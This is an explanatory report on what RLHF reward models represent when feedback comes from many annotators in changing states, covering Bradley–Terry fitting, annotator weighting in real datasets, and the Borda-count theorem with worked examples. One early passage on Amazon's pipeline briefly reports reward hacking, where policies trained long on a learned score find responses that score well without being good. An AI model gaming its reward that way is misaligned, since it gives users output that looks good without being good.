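# What a reward model learned from human feedback represents when the feedback comes from different people at different times

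## How a reward model is learned and then used

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it to predict human judgements, so a higher number should mean that people are more likely to prefer the response. They then train a second system, such as a chatbot, to produce responses that score highly. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is useful because most people can pick the better of two answers to an open-ended request, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

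In this report, an annotator is anyone whose judgements are used as training data, whether a paid worker or a user of the product. A comparison is one annotator's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. The policy is how the AI system chooses its outputs, which for a language model means the probability it gives to each possible response.

### Two phases

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made comparisons work as a training signal for large neural networks. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. They could also call a tie, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each clip, or declare the clips incomparable, in which case the pair was left out.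 The researchers fitted a network to these choices and used its output as the reward for training the agents. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the method into a general research programme with two parts, learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training a policy to score well on it. They described this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. They assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The user would keep giving feedback while the agent learned, so both parts would run at the same time. They explicitly left out of scope whose preferences the agent should follow and how to trade off one user's preferences against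 another's. They considered a single agent and a single user, and held that the approach would work under any answer to those questions, given enough feedback.

Developers still use the two phases described in both papers, but they now use them differently. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned a raw open language model into an assistant in eight stages. Several of the earlier stages reward things a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. Training against a learned reward model comes last and is meant to improve open-ended quality, which no program can verify. The team put it last because a policy trained for a long time to raise a learned score tends to find responses that score well without being good. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by another language model, the system's win rate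 rose from 38.6% to 53.0% during this stage. The team gathered no new human judgements for any of this and instead used an existing open reward model, along with whatever judgements it had been trained on.

Some developers have also moved to generative reward models, which are language models that reason in writing before they give a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, cites several studies in which generative models generalise better than the traditional scoring network. People still supply the preferences. For the later models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA added newly collected preference data to a training blend similar to its earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models. The formulas below describe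 the traditional scoring network, because most of the theory is about that kind and Amazon used it.

### From choices to scores

A developer usually builds a reward model by adding one small output layer to a language model. The layer converts the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, typically at the last token, into a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard way to fit that number to comparisons.

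The fit needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that an annotator prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)).

Each response has a positive strength, e raised to its score, and wins in proportion to its share of the two strengths. Dividing top and bottom by A's strength gives the form most papers use,

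P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 point gives about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison the quantity to minimise, the logistic loss, is

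loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the network currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference of 1 gives a predicted probability of 0.731 that an annotator picks A. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the annotator picks B, the loss is −log 0.269, or 1.313. Training then shifts the scores towards the recorded choice, in proportion to the probability the network had given the opposite choice, which is 0.269 after the expected choice of A and 0.731 after the surprising choice of B.

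If ten comparisons of the same pair favor A seven times and B three times, the loss is lowest when σ of the score difference, A minus B, equals 0.7. That difference is log(7/3), or about 0.85. More training won't bring the loss to zero, because no single score difference can predict both answers with certainty. A reader who knows the fitted difference can therefore recover the 70/30 split, but can't learn anything about where the 30% came from.

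Only differences enter the formula, as Lambert points out, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The effect is easy to see in real numbers. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over three public preference datasets:

| Dataset | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 |

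The losing responses in the first row score far above the winning ones in the third, but that doesn't mean they are better, because the scores have no common zero across datasets. Scores are meaningful only when compared within a row, and they don't measure an absolute amount of satisfaction.

Christiano and colleagues made one allowance for human error. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, since people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is clearly better. They used the same rate for every contractor and every time of day.

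### From scores to behaviour

In the second phase the developer freezes the reward model, or borrows a frozen one, and trains the policy to earn high scores. If high scores were the only goal, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response scores highest, including responses whose high score is an error of the reward model. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats this kind of training as a form of voting, the policy π maximises

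average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response drawn from the policy and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant β is the tilt strength. A large β makes the penalty cheap, so training pushes hard towards high scores. (Many papers use the same letter for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse.)

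This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short enough to give. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, works through it for one prompt at a time. The unknowns are the probabilities π(y | x), which must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so the quantity r(x, y) − (1/β) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) must have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

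π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)).

A response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score). The penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so this solution is unique. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt again changes nothing, since it multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor. A response that the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution shows in which direction and by how much the scores shift each response's probability.

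In the earlier example, response A won the vote seven to three, which gave a score gap of 0.85. Suppose the starting model produces only these two responses, equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy gives A 70% of the time, the same as its share of the votes. With β = 5, it gives A about 98.6% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that when β is large, even a small gap in scores can move a lot of probability, so a minor error in the first phase can become a major one in the second.

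### What the formulas leave out

The score r(x, y) takes only a prompt and a response as inputs, not the annotator or the date. A developer may well record both, but the loss doesn't use them. As Halpern and colleagues put it, annotators in this scheme are interchangeable, and the fit treats their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one common truth.

A reward model can fail to represent a change in one person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food. Suppose the assistant's developer had been collecting comparisons from her. On Sunday, she compares two responses to a prompt about dinner and prefers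 the one with a vegetable stew to the one with a burger. On Friday evening, tired and hungry, she gets the same prompt and responses and prefers the burger. If these two opposite records are the only training data, the loss is smallest when the stew and the burger have equal scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores represent indifference, but Alice had a preference on both days. Two people with fixed and opposite tastes would have produced the same pair of records.

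*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) named the general problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The paper writes the value of a response as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is a hidden variable. In Alice's case, z is Sunday or Friday. The data then show only how often one response beats another averaged over z, which for stew against burger is half the time. The annotator's identity is also hidden context, and so is the instruction the annotator was following, if a developer pools data from workers who looked for helpfulness with data from workers who looked for harmlessness. The paper also mentions preferences that shift with the day of the week or the month when the date is not an input to the model.

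The part of hidden context that changed between Alice's Sunday and her Friday is her cognitive state, θ. Carroll and colleagues use this term for everything about a person at a given moment that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. (They use it to build a formal model of decisions under changing preferences, the dynamic-reward decision process.) The definition is deliberately broad. Alice may have changed her mind about her health, learned something about burgers, or only skipped lunch, and each of these is a change in θ.

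How much of θ stays hidden depends on the input. If Alice's prompt had included the sentence "I'm trying to look after my heart", a reward model could have learned to score the stew higher for such prompts. Carroll and colleagues think this is fairly plausible when people give feedback on their own interactions with a system that has a long record of them, such as a recommender system. It is much less plausible for a paid annotator reading someone else's conversation, because the conversation may reveal nothing about who the annotator is or what sort of day they are having.

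The standard procedure relies on three unstated assumptions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists them: each person has a preference about a given response, the annotation task captures that preference, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. The paper argues that how far the first two hold depends on the task, the content and the annotator, and that the field has no tools yet to tell how far they hold for a given answer.

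Without such assumptions, what does the fit work from? Carroll and colleagues give the plainest statement. The procedure yields one static reward function. If people gave the feedback at different times and in different cognitive states, and if there were several of them, then that function is a mixture across the people and across the states they were in while the developer was collecting their judgements. In symbols, the choice probability that reward-model training tries to match is

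P(A preferred to B) = Σ w(i, θ) × P(person i in state θ prefers A to B),

where the sum runs over every person and every state in the data. The numbers w(i, θ) are the mixture weights, the shares of the data that come from each person in each state. Nobody chooses them as such. They follow from who signed up for the work, how many comparisons each person completed, and when.

The effects of raters' passing states might cancel out, which would make the mixture harmless. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), if these effects are independent across people and over time, and centre on a stable preference, they behave like ordinary noise and fade as the dataset grows. If some states are common over a long period and push judgements the same way, their influence can remain no matter how much data is averaged. Fitting the reward model turns the mixture of choice probabilities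 into one score per response, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank responses by a known voting rule, the Borda count. Carroll and colleagues expected the mixture as a whole to be very hard to analyse. It remains unclear whose judgement the score represents, and from which moment.

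## Who gives the feedback, and when

The usual loss is an average over all N comparisons in the dataset, so each comparison adds 1/N to the mixture weight of the person who made it, in the state they were in at the time. An annotator who supplied 4% of the comparisons has 4% of the weight, and if they made a quarter of them during one bad week, that week has 1% of the total weight.

Developers can shift these weights by changing how they count comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, but OpenAI divided the loss for each prompt by its number of pairs, so every prompt had equal weight regardless of how many responses were ranked.

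Each person's share of the overall feedback is only a rough guide to their influence on a particular score, because it also matters who judged which prompts. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. The feedback on such a prompt comes from one person at one time. The reward model mixes in other people's judgments only because it generalizes from each prompt to similar ones, so its score for a recipe depends mostly on who judged the recipes.

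### Pools and batches

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Before hiring, its researchers tested how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. They also graded the candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis (22% each), followed by Americans (17%).

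These contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To see how much the reward model depended on particular people, the team split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the pool. This is less reassuring because one company's researchers had screened everyone in the pool for agreement with themselves.

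Anthropic screened its annotators much more lightly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, began with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these workers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote well and varied their topics. They didn't select for agreement, and later found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

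The regular team eventually had around 30 people, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers by the task, which rewards speed. They supplied 80–85% of the team's comparisons in a typical week, so their judgments had four to six times the weight of the Upwork workers' judgments.

Anthropic's data came in three parts, each with responses from a different generation of models:

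| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses, picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models retrained about weekly, over about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the judgements about harm therefore concern the initial model's outputs. The workforce also changed during the project. At one point the workers' ratings showed a smaller gap between the models than in an earlier study. Bai and colleagues thought the main reason was a change in how the models generated text, but suggested that the workers' expectations might also have shifted because they had grown used to better models. If so, exposure to the newer models had changed θ for the people judging the older ones.

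Meta's data grew much faster. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open language models of that name, lists 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators, who got quicker with practice. The last batch was larger than the first six combined, and the last three made up 45% of the total. The later comparisons also differed in kind, because Meta drew responses from its latest model each time. As the model improved, annotators more often reported that the two responses were nearly equal. Meta had also asked them to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones.

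Meta deliberately set some of the proportions in its training data. For example, it trained its safety reward model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. But setting the proportions of datasets doesn't control how much the feedback from any one person or week counts.

An invented project with 100 annotators and 14 weeks of work shows how uneven contributions and uneven batches combine. Twenty people supply 80% of the comparisons, as in Anthropic's early data, and the last three weeks supply 45%, as in Meta's. Assume that prolific and occasional annotators spread their work over the weeks in the same way. The table shows each group's share of the weight and, in brackets, the share it would have if every person counted equally in every week.

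| | First 11 weeks | Last 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prolific annotators | 44% (15.7%) | 36% (4.3%) |
| 80 occasional annotators | 11% (62.9%) | 9% (17.1%) |

Each prolific annotator has 4% of the weight, 16 times the 0.25% that each occasional annotator has. The judgements that twenty people gave in three weeks make up 36% of the total weight. Suppose those judgements favor response A over response B 80% of the time, and all others favor A 40% of the time. The weighted average preference for A is then 54%. With equal shares it would be 42%, so B would be preferred overall.

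Commercial data still arrives in batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early data, so the data they keep comes disproportionately from later weeks. The vendor's staffing also affects the timing, since developers must book annotators weeks ahead for subjects such as mathematics or coding.

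Outsiders can rarely do this arithmetic for recent models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

### Datasets that record who answered

Two public datasets include an identifier for each annotator, so it is possible to calculate how much weight each annotator has and to change it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the older one. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants chose their own topics and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked everyone for six conversations, so the participants have roughly equal weights by design. All the data was collected within a month, and each person's feedback comes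 from a single task that took 70 minutes on average.

The participants disagreed a good deal, and their preferences depended partly on where they lived. Kirk and colleagues combined the ratings into a ranking of the 21 models and recomputed it for subgroups. One of Google's models fell four places among participants in the US, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Rankings differed partly because people chose different topics, but people also disagreed when they asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and preferences still differed within such groups of near-identical prompts.

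The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated lower. Groups of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but worse for its non-white members. US participants preferred even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it beside at most three others.

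PRISM also shows that a group's weight can differ by topic. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones, and women and non-binary people raised gender issues more than men. A reward model trained on such data would lean towards older people's judgements on elections, even though every participant had about the same total weight.

The newer dataset, Community Alignment, is much larger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected it for Meta from annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They compare it with PRISM and with Anthropic's public data:

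| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

The prompts with ten or more annotators are especially useful because they let a researcher observe disagreement directly instead of inferring it from similar prompts.

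Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that better recruitment can't fix. They asked 15,000 people, in representative samples from the same five countries, to choose among responses that were more traditional or more secular, and that stressed security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But almost all of the 21 language models they tested gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

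This matters because annotators usually choose among responses that such models generate. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the ordinary way, the set included a response with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. An annotator with traditional values may therefore have no chance to express them, even if the annotator's choices get full weight in the data. Asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

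The team then tried to train models towards each set of values. With responses drawn the ordinary way, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance. With the deliberately varied responses, they won about 70–90% of the time. A language model made the choices, so the experiment isolates the effect of which responses were offered and doesn't test human annotators.

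### What annotators are asked for

So far, we have treated a comparison as a report of what the annotator prefers. Kirk and colleagues asked annotators for their preferences and deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. OpenAI gave its contractors written instructions, answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and revised the instructions during the project. The instructions put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. A contractor comparing the same two responses could therefore correctly choose one for the training data and the other for the final evaluation, even if their own preferences hadn't changed.

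Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors, and also to their own, since they wrote the instructions. The contractors' preferences depended on those instructions, on the fact that this was a paid job, and on who was paying. OpenAI's customers also had an influence because they wrote most of the prompts, and many of these customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

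In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for. They may provide evidence about, for example, whether a statement is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, whose decision should count because of who they are.

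The choice affects what a developer should do about disagreement. If annotators stand in for the developer, disagreement is error, and it makes sense to drop people who often differ from the researchers. But if annotators represent the public, dropping those people removes views the developer meant to collect. Coyne places InstructGPT mostly under extension and Anthropic's project under evidence, since Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Neither project fits its category completely; Anthropic, for example, also discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which mixed its own judgement into theirs.

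Many instructions don't say whose standards annotators should apply. OpenAI asked contractors to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have read this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne thinks such confusion may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. If so, the data also mixes different readings of the task. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding what role annotators have in each.

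Commercial reward models are probably best described as representing the developer's instructions as the annotators interpret them. But annotators can interpret the same instructions differently. OpenAI's contractors disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons, even though they had passed a screening test and could ask questions. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the developer had no single judgement for annotators to follow.

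### Standards suited to a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system should be aligned with the standards appropriate to its job rather than with annotators' preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant. When annotators judge which response is less harmful, they are applying a standard of harmlessness, and a machine can learn an approximation of that standard from their choices. On this account, it is a mistake to describe RLHF as recovering a "true reward function" in somebody's head. They also argue that all the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on the standards.

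This view makes some of the mixture less troubling. Alice, who preferred the stew on Sunday and the burger on Friday, may give the same answer on both days if she is asked what a good assistant would do for someone with her health problems. Her hunger on Friday would then be a source of error, and a developer could reasonably try to average it out.

*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations, also rejects matching preferences, but warns that people with harmful values would bring those values to the negotiation, which might then endorse them. It proposes a minimum set of objective requirements that nobody can bargain away, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of preferences that people actually have. These requirements protect against a bad agreement, but somebody still has to decide what they are.

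A second difficulty is that comparisons reveal little about the standards behind them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that preference data can show that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another group does the opposite, but not why. A principled disagreement then looks like a difference in taste. The data also look the same whether an annotator chose a response by the standard of a good assistant or simply liked it. Written reasons help, and annotators gave them for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment, but the usual training loss uses only the choice.

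PRISM gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to agree on the standards. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Most people could probably accept a standard of accuracy for assistants, but they would find it much harder to agree on how an assistant should handle values, where a standard would be needed most.

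### Human comparisons beside AI judges

By 2025 and 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of preference data. Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, but that many new teams skip human collection and use AI judgements or an existing reward model, as Amazon's team did. Nobody outside the leading developers knows what balance of human and AI judgements they use. Researchers have few public datasets to study, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, went back to PRISM because few other datasets had the features it needed.

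An AI judge is a language model that compares responses in place of a person. It may work from a rubric, a list of criteria for marking a response, or from a constitution, a written set of general principles. Coyne notes that AI judgements are much cheaper than human ones, and that early studies found they worked about as well or better on benchmarks.

These methods remove the effect of the annotator's mood on the day, but they don't remove the mixture. With a constitution, part of the mixture comes from the people who wrote the principles and is fixed at the date of writing. The rest comes from the judge. Coyne explains that a model applying a word such as "harmful" relies on what it absorbed from an enormous amount of human text, which may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both. That text also has a cutoff date. If the judge was trained on human comparisons, it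 also carries over their mixture weights. So does a borrowed reward model, whose annotators may have finished their work years before anyone used it.

Some variants change who is in the mixture. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles, and a language model applies them. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to extract principles from existing human annotations, which puts an old mixture of feedback into words. Written principles have a clear advantage over a set of weights because people can read them and object to them. But if people change their minds, the principles stay the same until somebody rewrites them.

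Feedback from users is more up to date. Lambert describes chatbots that show a user two responses and ask which is better, or collect a thumbs up or down. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to evaluate their models. A developer who trains on it gets a mixture of preferences that keeps changing as people do and gives the most weight to whoever clicks most often.

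## What the fitted score is when annotators disagree

With only two responses, the majority's choice gets the higher score, by log(p / (1 − p)) if its share of the judgements is p. With three or more, a single set of scores has to fit every pair at once. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) stresses that a loss that gives the majority's choice the higher score on a single pair can fail to do so in a larger set.

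### The Borda theorem

The Borda score of a response is the probability that it is preferred to another randomly chosen response in a randomly chosen judgement. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, whose 18th-century voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The Borda score is the total number of points, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The theorem concerns one prompt and makes four assumptions:

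- The developer has unlimited data, and so knows the exact share P(a, c) of judgements that prefer a to c, for every pair.
- Every pair counts equally, and the same mixture of people and cognitive states judges all of them.
- Each response can take any score, whatever the scores of the others.
- The loss reaches its minimum at finite scores.

Under these assumptions, the Bradley–Terry fit gives a a higher score than b exactly when a has the higher Borda score.

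The proof takes a few lines. The loss is

L = −Σ P(a, c) × log σ(r(a) − r(c)),

summed over all ordered pairs of different responses. At the minimum the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response a this means

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a, c),

where both sums run over every response c other than a. The left side adds up the wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side adds up its actual wins. With n responses, the actual wins come to (n − 1) × Borda(a). Now add σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides, as if a had also met itself and tied. This gives

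f(r(a)) = (n − 1) × Borda(a) + 1/2, with f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) over all n responses.

The function f is the same for every response, and it always increases with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and the reverse. ∎

The last assumption fails if, for example, annotators always prefer one response to all the others, because the loss keeps falling as that response's score grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on the squared scores, and prove that the ranking still follows the Borda score.

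The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that a single set of strengths produced the win probabilities. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda voting in nearly its present form in 2009. Hollender and Kraiczy also credit them in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF in 2023 and extended it to hidden context. The proof above follows the short version in Halpern and colleagues' survey.

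### A majority favorite that loses

Suppose 60% of judgements rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although A beats B in 60% of the judgements and ranks first overall in the same 60%. The fitted scores predict that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. The true figure is 60% in each case, but the predictions add up to the correct total of 1.2 wins because the fit preserves each response's total rather than its individual results.

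Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same proportions in a story about five people choosing a color, and find the outcome counterintuitive. But it can be defended, because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability, so it tends to pick a compromise over a response that divides people. Critics reply that the rule gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

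The dependence on C is harder to defend. If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. When C is present, A needs more than two-thirds of the judgements to score higher than B.

Extra copies of a response can also change the result. Suppose the language model produced A in four wordings, and annotators split evenly between them. Each version of A then has a Borda score of 0.54 and B has 0.52, so A wins. Halpern and colleagues consider this a realistic problem, because language models tend to produce many variants of a few answers. They describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, though the developer still has to decide which responses count as close.

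Annotators can also exploit the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A claimed to rank C above B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule generally gives people a reason to do this. Paid annotators who never see the other candidates probably have little opportunity, but an organised group of users might.

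### One person, rested and tired

The 60% and the 40% in the example could come from the same person. Alice, who preferred a vegetable stew to a burger on Sunday and the burger on Friday evening, might give 60% of her judgements when rested and 40% when tired. With an omelette also on the menu, she ranks the stew first, the omelette second and the burger last when she is rested. When she is tired, she ranks the omelette first, the burger second and the stew last.

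In the mixture formula, the chance that a judgement prefers the stew to the omelette is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Two groups of people with fixed tastes, making up 60% and 40% of the data, give the same probabilities for all three pairs of dishes. The loss depends on the data only through these probabilities, so the fitted scores are identical: 0 for the stew, 0.31 for the omelette and −1.24 for the burger.

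The usual defence of the Borda rule applies less easily here. Between two groups, the omelette is a compromise that spares 40% of people their last choice. Alice doesn't need a compromise, since an assistant could recommend the stew when she is rested and the omelette when she is tired. The omelette also scores higher than the stew in the fit partly because of where she ranks the burger. The result depends on when the developer asked her, too. If she had given 70% of her judgements while rested, the stew would have won.

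### Borda scores and average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer could learn how much good a response does on average from numerical ratings of utility, if people could report such ratings accurately. In the notation of hidden context, this average is the mean of u(a, z) over everyone's circumstances z. Unlike ratings, comparisons record only which response is better, not by how much.

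Suppose 80% of people prefer X to Y by 1 point, and 20% prefer Y to X by 10 points. On average, Y is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But if everyone picks the response they value more, X wins 80% of the comparisons, and its fitted score is higher than Y's by log 4, or about 1.39. If choices are noisy instead, with each person following Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their own utilities, the 80% pick X about 73% of the time and the 20% almost never pick it, so X still wins 58% of all comparisons.

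Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company offers high-school students an AI assistant for college admissions and asks them which responses are helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users, perhaps 80%, come from high-income families and would rather read something else. The reward model therefore learns to score responses that mention the grant lower, and the trained assistant mentions it less. This is a little more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students don't find out how they could afford college.

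This isn't only a matter of majorities outvoting minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case in which the majority is right about every pair, in the sense that it always prefers the response with the higher average utility, and the fit still gets the order wrong:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of judgements, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.60 |
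| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 for all | 2 | 0.25 |

The 10% who value B at 1 are among the 40% who value A at 0. A beats B 60% of the time and has more than twice B's average utility, but B gets the higher score.

An identity in the same paper explains the gap. A response's Borda score is the fraction of possible responses it beats for each person in each state, counting ties as half, averaged over the mixture. The score therefore depends on where each person ranks the response, and a strongly preferred first choice counts the same as a mildly preferred one. When most responses are middling and a few are very good or very bad, large differences at the extremes count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

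Whether this is a flaw depends on the case. It hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and ranks limit how much any one judgement can count. Average utility also requires a common scale on which one person's 10 points can outweigh another's 1, and it is unclear how anyone would establish that scale. The same difficulty arises when comparing Alice's Sundays with her Fridays.

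Changing the voting rule wouldn't recover average utility either. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair to prove that no method that takes only such comparisons as input can always rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited data. (A later line of work measures the worst-case loss, called distortion.)

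### When disagreement really is noise

The usual model treats conflicting choices as noise, but *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* points out that real disagreements often come from differences in values. When is the usual model good enough?

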